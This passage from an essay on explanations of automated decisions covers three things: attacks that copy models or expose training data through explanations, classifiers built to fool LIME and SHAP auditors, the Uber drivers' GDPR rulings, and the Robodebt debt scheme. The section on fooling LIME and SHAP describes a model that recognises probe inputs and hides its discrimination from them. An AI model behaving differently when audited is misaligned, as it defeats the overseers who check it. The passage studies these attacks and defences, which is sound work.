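An outsider who sees only the scores needs to submit four invented applications to recover this formula. An application with zero for every input scores 50, which is b. Changing late payments to one lowers the score to 42, so the weight for late payments is −8. Two more applications give the other two weights. A linear model with d inputs has d + 1 unknown numbers, so recovering them takes d + 1 well-chosen queries.

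Now suppose the lender explains each score with a gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each input changes. In a linear model, the gradient is the same for everyone and equals w, which here is (−8, 3, −0.5). An applicant with two late payments, four years in her job and debts of 20% scores 36. Her inputs contribute −16 + 12 − 10 = −14, so b must be 50. One explained score is enough to recover the whole model, even with a thousand inputs.

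A competitor could use the copy for free. A dishonest broker could test thousands of false applications on it without the lender noticing, then submit only the one that works.

### Copying more complex models

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), Milli, Schmidt and colleagues tested how much gradient explanations help an attacker copy neural networks. They began with models that recognise handwritten digits in 784-pixel images. One gradient and one score were enough to copy the simplest model, while using scores alone took 784 queries. A 95% accurate copy of a more complex network took 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without. The advantage shrank to about tenfold for two larger networks trained on colour photographs.

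The attack also worked without pictures of digits. When the researchers sent random noise to the more complex digit network, 10 gradient queries produced a copy with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 queries without gradients produced one with 71%. Smoothing the gradients by averaging them, as some explanation software does, gave almost no protection.

They also proved that for a two-layer network with d inputs and h hidden units, the number of gradient queries needed grows roughly as h log h, regardless of d. Without gradients, the number of queries grows at least as fast as d × h.

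A refused applicant might well receive a counterfactual explanation, though she is unlikely to receive a gradient. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on copying models. In one, which used census data on incomes, Aïvodji and colleagues made 1,000 queries that returned counterfactuals and built a copy that agreed with the original model about 93% of the time. In another, Khouna and colleagues recovered decision trees and random forests exactly.

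This is compatible with the theorem from Günther and colleagues that a counterfactual may rule out nothing about how a flexible model treats other people. The theorem concerns certainty, and an attacker can do well with good guesses. He can also choose a thousand applications to ask about, while the applicant has only her own. Khouna's attack also depends on counterfactuals with a guarantee that no smaller change of the same kind would have worked. A similar guarantee makes a counterfactual informative to an applicant, so here the interests of applicants and attackers coincide.

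More detail doesn't always help an attacker, however. Oksuz and colleagues found no type of explanation that was unsafe in every setting. They argue that researchers should compare the same attacker with and without the explanation:

added risk = success with outputs and explanations − success with outputs alone

Many studies improve the attack method at the same time as they add explanations, so their headline results exaggerate what the explanations contributed.

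*Cutpurse* (2026), which studies how explanations help attackers copy models of tabular data, cites evidence that explanations also reduce the number of queries needed to find inputs a model will misjudge.

### Finding out whose data trained the model

Attackers may be more interested in the people behind the training data than in the model. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) uses six datasets, including one on diabetic patients at 130 US hospitals. Anyone who could tell that a neighbour's record was in that dataset would learn that she had diabetes.

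In the main experiments, the attacker tried to tell which records in a set came from the training data. Half of them did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker requested a gradient explanation for each record and measured how much its numbers varied. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the records a model is trained on, so small changes to those records make little difference to the output, and their gradients contain small, similar numbers. Large, varied numbers suggest that the model was not trained on the record.

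The researchers ran 100 attacks on each dataset. The attacks beat guessing on shopping histories and Texas hospital stays, but not on census records, diabetic patients' records or two image collections. The Texas model had partly memorised its training data, since it was correct on 98% of those records but only 52% of new ones. The census model was correct on 85% of both. Developers can therefore remove much of the risk by preventing memorisation, although the attacks also failed on the image models, which had memorised their data. An attacker who already knew the model's error on each record gained nothing more from the explanation.

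Some explanations reveal training records directly by listing those that most influenced an output. Shokri and colleagues trained simple models on 2,000 records and requested an explanation for each record. When the explanations listed ten records, 75% of the diabetic patients appeared in their own explanations, which proves that they were in the training data. The figure was 95% for Asian American patients and 74% for white patients. Even when the explanations listed five records, they exposed every child under ten, a group that made up 0.2% of the data.

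Unusual records tend to have more influence, which puts many minorities at greater risk. But in the census data, explanations with ten records exposed 19% of Black people, compared with 28% of everyone. The expert in CK's case wanted D&B to give her 25 other people's assessments for comparison, which would have created a similar risk unless D&B removed anything that could identify them.

Newer studies have tested attacks that use counterfactuals. Oksuz and colleagues describe one that measures how far each applicant in a home-equity credit dataset is from the nearest counterfactual the software finds. It correctly identified 5.13% of the people in the training data and wrongly included 1% of those who were not. At that rate, an attack on a bank's model trained on 100,000 customers would expose about 5,000 of them. In several tests on two other datasets, the method did little better than guessing.

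An explanation can also reveal private information about the person it describes, even if her record was never in the training data. In a linear model, the SHAP contribution of an input is its weight multiplied by the difference between her value and the average. Suppose the weight for late payments is −8, the average applicant has 0.5 late payments, and the explanation gives a contribution of −12. She must have two late payments, because −8 × (2 − 0.5) = −12. A landlord who saw this explanation and knew the weight and the average could work out her number of late payments.

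Less exact versions of this attack work on complex models. Luo and colleagues reconstructed people's private data from SHAP reports on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, according to Oksuz and colleagues. Duddu and Boutet inferred sensitive attributes such as race or sex from explanations. They could do this even when the model had never received those attributes, because other inputs were related to them.

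### Biased models with innocent explanations

A company that wants to hide discrimination can also attack the explanation itself. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this against two methods that explain a model's decision by querying the model with altered versions of a real case. Many of the altered cases are implausible, such as a 19-year-old who has spent 30 years in the same job. The researchers built classifiers that could recognise these artificial cases and apply a harmless rule to them, while deciding real cases by race or sex alone. The explanation then described the harmless rule.

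They tested this on data about 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The table shows how often the method failed to rank race or sex as the most important input, even though the classifier decided real cases on that input alone. The figures are for the simplest version of the harmless rule.

| Data | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Decisions that stayed the same after the change to fool SHAP |
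|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The last column shows that the classifiers built to fool SHAP did not reproduce every biased decision, because they sometimes mistook a real person for an artificial case and applied the harmless rule. The classifiers built to fool LIME reproduced them all.

A much simpler test, counting real decisions by group, would have caught all of them. The classifier for defendants gave one result to every Black defendant and the other to everyone else, so an auditor who counted real decisions by race would have noticed immediately. A company that discriminated only slightly would be harder to catch by counting, especially if its applicants differed in other ways.

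Researchers have continued to work on both attacks and defences. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack on SHAP and LIME. Günther and colleagues cite a 2025 study of manipulated SHAP values and earlier work showing that a dishonest developer can train a model to give unstable counterfactuals.

The weakness that lets a company fool LIME may also protect privacy. LIME gave the attackers in Shokri's smaller experiments no advantage over guessing, and the researchers suspect this is because it relies on cases unlike anything in the training data. They note that one could call this a flaw, because an accurate explanation of a model that has memorised people's records should reflect that.

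### Uber's drivers and the secrecy of fraud checks

Companies also cite security when they refuse to explain real decisions. Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts because it concluded they were committing fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the resulting rulings, nobody contacted the drivers personally or heard their side, and they lost a significant part of their income. A group of London drivers, supported by a union, sued Uber and its competitor Ola in the Netherlands under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which CK also relied on against D&B.

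Uber claimed that a risk team in Kraków had manually investigated every suspected fraud, so the decisions were not solely automated and the right to an explanation did not apply. It also claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* reports that the platforms argued that disclosing information about fraud allegations would undermine their security. The same concern is behind DWP's omissions from the public register.

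The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held on 4 April 2023 that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had seen no example of the risk team talking to a driver after a temporary block and then deciding whether to make it permanent. A lower court had accepted the reviews as genuine, according to Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers.

The court also rejected the secrecy argument. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings (Metikoš, 2023), the court considered a complete refusal neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could disclose part of the information and still protect their secrets. They had to tell drivers which factors the system took into account and, in general terms, how much weight each had. The information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the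 decision.

It seems sensible to tell people what they are accused of, even if security justifies keeping the detection thresholds secret. Suppose Uber suspends a driver because his account was active on two phones at once. If Uber tells him so, he may be able to show that he was replacing a broken phone. A real fraudster would learn that Uber had noticed the second phone, but he already knew he was using it. Uber could still keep secret how long an overlap triggers an alert and which other signals it monitors.

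The rulings were only a partial victory, because the court rejected one driver's request and held that the right applies only to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes.

Winning in court also didn't guarantee an explanation. In October 2023, the District Court of Amsterdam found that Uber had still not properly explained the automated dismissal of two drivers. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by the drivers' union ADCU. Uber again cited trade secrets and human review, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*.

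The dispute has since moved from fraud to pay. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reported in September that the foundation WIE International had begun a collective action over the algorithms that set drivers' pay and allocate rides. Uber categorically rejects the allegations.

WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the foundation's claim, cites an estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers studied now earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. Consultants hired by the foundation made the estimate using ride data it had obtained through access requests, and no court has tested it. Even if the estimate proves wrong, it shows that disclosure can let outsiders investigate a system without its source code.

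### Explanation as an aid, a leak and a target

Security can be a reason to explain more, to explain less, or to check the explanation, depending on who might misuse it.

| Relation to security | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Aid | A fraud investigator sees that an alert rests only on a second phone, and checks before blocking the driver | Detailed explanations for staff |
| Leak | A broker uses true explanations to copy a lender's model | Limits on what outsiders receive |
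| Target of manipulation | A lender builds a model whose explanations conceal discrimination | Independent checks on the explanation |

An explanation that helps an organisation fix a weakness in its model can also help an attacker exploit it. If a SHAP chart shows that a lender's score depends heavily on an income figure nobody verifies, the lender can start asking for payslips, but a broker who sees the chart can start inflating incomes. It makes sense for the lender to show such charts to its staff first and fix the weakness before explaining scores to outsiders in the same detail.

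Secrecy reduces leaks but makes manipulation easier to hide. Uber's customers might benefit if fraudsters know less about its checks, but drivers then have less evidence to test whether an accusation is true. A company that withholds information for security reasons should therefore specify what an attacker could do with it. For example, someone can test the claim that a particular threshold would show fraudsters how long they can share an account, but not a general claim that disclosure would undermine security.

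### Less detail, fewer queries or a trusted examiner

A lender that wants to reveal less can add noise to its explanations or shorten them. Adding noise has had mixed results. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues describe, distorting the explanations changed the accuracy of the copied model by at most 0.65 percentage points. In another study, on protecting training data, combining noise with other changes reduced the leak by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average.

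Noise also makes explanations less accurate. If two inputs lowered a score by 5 and 4 points, a little noise could reverse their order, and the letter would then give the wrong main reason. This would be hard to reconcile with the CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied". Shortening an explanation is safer. "Your two late payments lowered your score most" is true and reveals much less about the model than a list of weights. But the applicant no longer learns how much she would have to change.

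Developers can instead train the model with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one person's record can affect the model. *Explanations Leak* (2026) combines this with another training technique and examines the effects on privacy, accuracy and explanation quality. But differential privacy protects only the people in the training data. It doesn't stop anyone from copying the model or working out an applicant's details from her own explanation. To guard against that, the lender has to control who can read stored explanations and delete them when it no longer needs them.

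Limiting queries has very little effect on honest applicants, since each of them needs an explanation of only one decision. A bank can require a real application and proof of identity, which would make an attack with 1,000 queries slow and expensive. These requirements would protect the three-input model less, because a broker with four clients who are different enough could recover the formula from their scores alone. Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts.

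A bank also cannot look up a safe query limit. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) notes that for many kinds of model, researchers have not yet established how many queries it takes to copy the model completely. A strict limit would also stop outside researchers from submitting hundreds of altered applications to test for bias. Withholding all explanations doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an attacker with enough access to the scores can compute his own.

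The most promising remedy is to give the applicant a short explanation and give the full model to a trusted examiner, who checks that the explanation is true. An authority or court could act as the examiner under the CJEU's procedure for trade secrets.

Slack and colleagues designed classifiers to fool regulators who could only send inputs and read outputs. An examiner should therefore be able to inspect the model, confirm that the same version made the real decisions, and compare those decisions across groups. The examiner then also has to protect the full model from theft.

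An examiner also can't replace the person accused. In the two-phone example, an expert with complete access could confirm that the system had detected both phones and applied its rule correctly. Only the driver would know that one of them was broken, and he could not say so until Uber told him why it had suspended him.

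## Robodebt, a debt calculation with no legal basis

To challenge a decision, people may need to know whether the organisation had the right to calculate it that way, as well as the facts and the calculation. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process, which became known as Robodebt, to demand money back from hundreds of thousands of people who had received social security benefits. The process needed only simple arithmetic, and no attacker interfered with it, but it produced false debts and had no basis in law.

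### How averaging produced false debts

Under Australian law, benefits depend on the income a person actually had in each fortnight. Robodebt instead took a person's income for a longer period from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights, and compared this average with the income the person had reported at the time. According to Beach (2026), the judge in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a person whose two figures differed had to explain why, and if she didn't supply enough information, the government decided that she owed a debt.

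A simplified example with invented figures shows the problem. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and spends 13 fortnights on benefit with no income, which she reports correctly. Her benefit would fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight.

averaged income = (13 × A$2,000 + 13 × A$0) / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

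supposed overpayment = 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450 a fortnight

false debt = 13 × A$450 = A$5,850

She received exactly what the law allowed and owes nothing. Now suppose a man earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the same year, claimed benefit for 13 of them and reported no income. His tax record also shows A$26,000, and the calculation again gives a debt of A$5,850, which he does owe. Because their yearly totals are the same, the government would need evidence of when each of them earned the money to tell which one owes a debt.

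The mistake affected many people because benefit recipients often have casual or intermittent work. Students were especially likely to have uneven earnings within a tax year because it doesn't coincide with the academic year, according to *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation whose author wrote an expert report on the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, notes that the government pursued supposed overpayments dating back to 2010–11. To disprove a debt, a former casual worker might have had to find payslips from a job she had left years before.

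The government wrongly demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from their later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

### The warning that Cabinet did not receive

Government lawyers warned of the legal problem before the scheme began, and Beach quotes the Royal Commission's account of how that warning disappeared. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. The department's policy advice was that the resulting debts might also be wrong. In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, received a briefing that the plan would need new legislation.

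By early March, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal stating that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the government would not change how it assessed income. Cabinet approved the scheme as part of a package that ministers expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Commission found that Morrison knew the plan involved averaging and allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the legal advice had apparently changed.

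The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the government kept using it. The Commission concluded that by early 2017, almost three years before the scheme ended, it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. It also found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

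Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, had expected to explain how such an unreliable method became government policy, but she wrote in her preface that she was startled by the "myriad of other ways" the scheme had failed the public interest (reproduced in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). Her report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and the prime minister repeated those words when he released it (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

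### Two settlements

Benefit recipients began a class action in November 2019, and the government admitted during the case that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied only on averaging. It promised to cancel these debts and refund the money it had collected. It also agreed to pay A$112 million, without admitting liability, and the court approved this settlement in June 2021.

The Federal Court of Australia's summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) calls the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". The judge thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful.

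The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the recipients' lawyers had never seen. In 2024 two members of the class action asked to appeal against the settlement so they could bring a new claim of misfeasance in public office. They would have had to prove that officials knew the scheme was unlawful and likely to harm people, or were recklessly indifferent to both.

The government settled before the appeal hearing. On 23 June 2026, Beach set aside the earlier settlement orders with both sides' consent and approved payments of up to A$548.5 million on top of the original A$112 million. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million in compensation, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. Beach thought the evidence of misfeasance was stronger for the period from 2017 than for 2015. Because the parties settled, no court has ruled on whether any official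 committed misfeasance.

According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. That is almost exactly the sum of the two settlements and the A$1.763 billion in debts. If SBS News added these amounts to get its figure, most of the "cost" is money the government was never owed.

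### What an audit and an explanation would have found

Robodebt could have done very well in a security audit. Auditors might have confirmed that the income figures matched the tax office's records, that only authorised staff could change them, and that the logs were complete. These findings would have held for the woman's debt, even though it was false. The system also did what the government had intended, so it could have met the broad NIST definition of assurance, which requires confidence that a system functions as intended.

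Explanation methods would have done little better. For the woman in the example, SHAP could attribute most of the debt to her yearly income of A$26,000. A counterfactual explanation could show that she would have owed nothing if she had earned A$2,600 or less that year, an average of A$100 a fortnight. Both explanations would describe the calculation accurately, but neither would show that the government needed evidence of her income in each fortnight.

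A simple test of decision accuracy would have been more useful. The government could have taken a few hundred debts calculated from averaged income, obtained each person's payslips and recalculated the benefits fortnight by fortnight. That would have revealed false debts like the woman's, but a lawyer would still have had to determine whether the law allowed the government to estimate income.

### Why an explanation is not a justification

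Robodebt illustrates a more general argument about explanations. No single author puts it in exactly this form, but it combines points from several works:

1. An explanation of a decision describes how someone or something produced it.
2. A justification gives reasons why the decision is right or lawful, and these reasons depend on facts and rules outside the calculation.
3. A true description of a calculation does not establish that anyone had the right to use it.
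4. People need to be able to judge and contest whether a decision about them is right or lawful.
5. Therefore, even a complete and accurate explanation may not give them everything they need.

Premise 1 uses "explanation" in a narrow sense that excludes justification. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, examined American credit law, the GDPR and the main technical methods, and concluded that all of them can show what rules a model follows, but not why those are the rules. The UK regulator's six kinds of explanation include justification, so anyone who uses the word in that sense will reject the premise. But that disagreement is only about the word, because SHAP provides no more justification under the broader definition.

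For premise 2, Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. A judge has to state the facts, cite the relevant law and connect the two with an argument, but nobody expects her to describe what happened in her brain as she decided. A debt notice that met the same standard would have listed the woman's income in each fortnight, the evidence for it and the legal provision that required her to repay the difference. The government could not have written such a notice for a debt that relied only on averaging.

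Premise 3 is easy to overlook because people often seem to see at once whether a rule is justified. Selbst and Barocas discuss a medical model that had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death from pneumonia. Patients with asthma did better because they went to hospital sooner and were treated faster. The explanation revealed the association, but people needed some knowledge of asthma to recognise that something was wrong. If the model had linked survival to skin cancer, even a doctor might not have known whether the association made sense.

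Under the 2021 court declarations, a Robodebt debt was invalid if the government had relied solely on income averaging and had no other evidence that the person had probably earned a constant income. The same calculation could therefore support a valid debt if the government had evidence that the person's wages were steady. An explanation of the arithmetic would be identical in both cases, so it would not show whether the debt was valid.

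### Why people might be owed an explanation

Premise 4 raises the question of why anyone has a right to reasons. Selbst and Barocas identify three common answers. One is that explanation is good in itself, because it respects a person's dignity and autonomy. They cite Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which a faceless bureaucracy makes decisions that the people affected can neither understand nor influence. They also cite the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people may accept an unfavourable result more readily if the process treats them with respect. Selbst and Barocas consider this value real but hard to weigh against accuracy or fairness. It also doesn't determine what kind of explanation a person should receive.

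Another answer is that explanations help people get a better result next time. This reasoning suits a credit applicant who can pay off a debt, but Selbst and Barocas object that it takes the rules for granted and makes people responsible for adapting to them. The objection is especially strong for Robodebt because the woman had already followed the rules. Advice on avoiding another debt might only have encouraged her to earn less or not to claim benefits she was entitled to.

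Selbst and Barocas are more interested in the remaining answer, that explanations let people debate whether a rule is justified. They set aside government decisions, which raise further questions about due process and the rule of law. The argument is stronger for those decisions, because an agency needs legal authority to demand money. In 2021 the court called it fundamental that the state have a proper legal basis before it claims that a citizen owes it a debt.

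In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on an interest in "informed self-advocacy". People need to understand the institutions that have power over them to pursue their interests and object to unfair treatment. She argues that this requires explanations of why an institution has its rules as well as how those rules led to a decision. By that standard, the woman in the example was owed both a description of averaging and the government's reasons for thinking it could use averaging.

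Górski reaches a similar conclusion about credit applicants for more practical reasons. He argues that developers created technical explanations for their own purposes, and that consumers need knowledge they can act on, which raw technical results don't provide. He concludes that consumers should receive a legal justification. That doesn't follow, because a plain explanation might also give them something to act on. "We assumed that you earned A$1,000 in each of these 13 fortnights" contains no legal reasoning, but the woman could reply that she had earned nothing.

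### Whether an explanation would have exposed the fault

That sentence also supports an objection to the whole argument, which is that people often discover from explanations that a justification is missing. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that people can't begin to debate whether a model is justified unless it is interpretable. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, observes that most research on explainable AI aims to help people assess whether decisions are justified. On this view, it is misleading to contrast explanation with justification.

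The history of Robodebt largely supports the objection. The department's lawyers raised the legal problem when they learned that the plan used averaging. Cabinet had less chance to notice it because the proposal concealed the averaging. The proposal also assured ministers that no new law was necessary, which shows a danger in Górski's preference for justification. A justification can be as misleading as an explanation if nobody can compare it with what the system does.

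But the objection doesn't refute the argument, which concludes only that explanations are insufficient. Selbst and Barocas themselves call them necessary. Morrison knew about averaging and the earlier legal advice, and tribunal members understood the method well enough to reject it many times. A better explanation of the arithmetic would not have ended the scheme, which continued because the people who saw the fault had no power to stop it and those with that power did not act.

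### Whether a technical framework can demand a justification

One could also object that justification is a legal matter. An engineer cannot decide what the Australian Social Security Act permits, and a tester cannot check that "all debts are lawful" the way she would check an access control. This is one reason OWASP leaves such matters to other frameworks. A technical certificate of lawfulness might even do harm if officials relied on it instead of legal advice, or if benefit recipients thought it meant they could not appeal.

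This is a good reason not to let technical standards settle legal questions, but they can still require an organisation to show that someone has answered them. For Robodebt, a framework could have required the government to record the following:

- the legal provision that authorised the debts, and the latest legal advice on it
- the evidence of income that the provision required
- the official responsible for responding when a tribunal rejected the method

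An auditor could then take 100 debts and look for the required evidence in each file. If the record required proof of actual fortnightly income, every debt that relied only on averaging would fail the audit. The auditor would only have to compare the files with the government's own statement of what the law required, without interpreting the law themselves.

Officials who gave Cabinet a false account could have put the same account in the record. Selbst and Barocas recommend giving outsiders access to documents about how a system was developed, including the options its developers rejected and the constraints they worked under. The 2014 advice was such a document, but it became public only years after the scheme had ended, through a Royal Commission that obtained more than 958,000 documents. Governments often keep legal advice confidential, so a rule requiring them to publish it would probably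 meet strong resistance. They could at least publish the legal provision and the evidence it requires.

### Lawfulness, fairness, responsibility and remedy

A decision can be unfair even if it is lawful. If Parliament had passed the legislation that officials first thought necessary, the woman's debt of A$5,850 might have been lawful, but she would still have had to repay money she had received correctly. The 2026 settlement presents a less clear-cut case. It gives no compensation to people who answered a Robodebt letter with accurate income information, because the government calculated their debts from that information and not from averages. One objector called this unacceptable because these people had "done nothing wrong". Beach understood the complaint but considered the exclusion fair, since the government never raised an unlawful debt against them.

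A court can declare a debt invalid without deciding who was to blame. A taskforce found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS News' *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) later found serious corrupt conduct by two officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson. Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation of the scheme.

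The NACC referred neither of them for prosecution. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that important admissions from the investigation are not admissible in criminal proceedings and that the remaining evidence was insufficient. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that witnesses must answer the NACC's questions, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against them. As a result, the public gets a fuller account of what happened but may have to accept that those responsible face few consequences beyond damage to their reputations.

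The remedy depends on the harm a person suffered and whether the debt was unlawful. People who repaid a debt that relied only on averaging can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without providing more evidence. People who received a demand but never paid can get A$1,000 if they show that it harmed them. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers some people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death.

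Holmes had recommended raising benefit rates rather than setting up a compensation scheme, which she thought would be too complex, SBS News reported. Higher rates would help people who need support now, but not someone who had repaid a false debt and since found work.

The compensation is also slow. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that people would receive it before the end of 2026, but Beach estimated that the last fixed payments would arrive in February 2027 and payments for individual claims in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.
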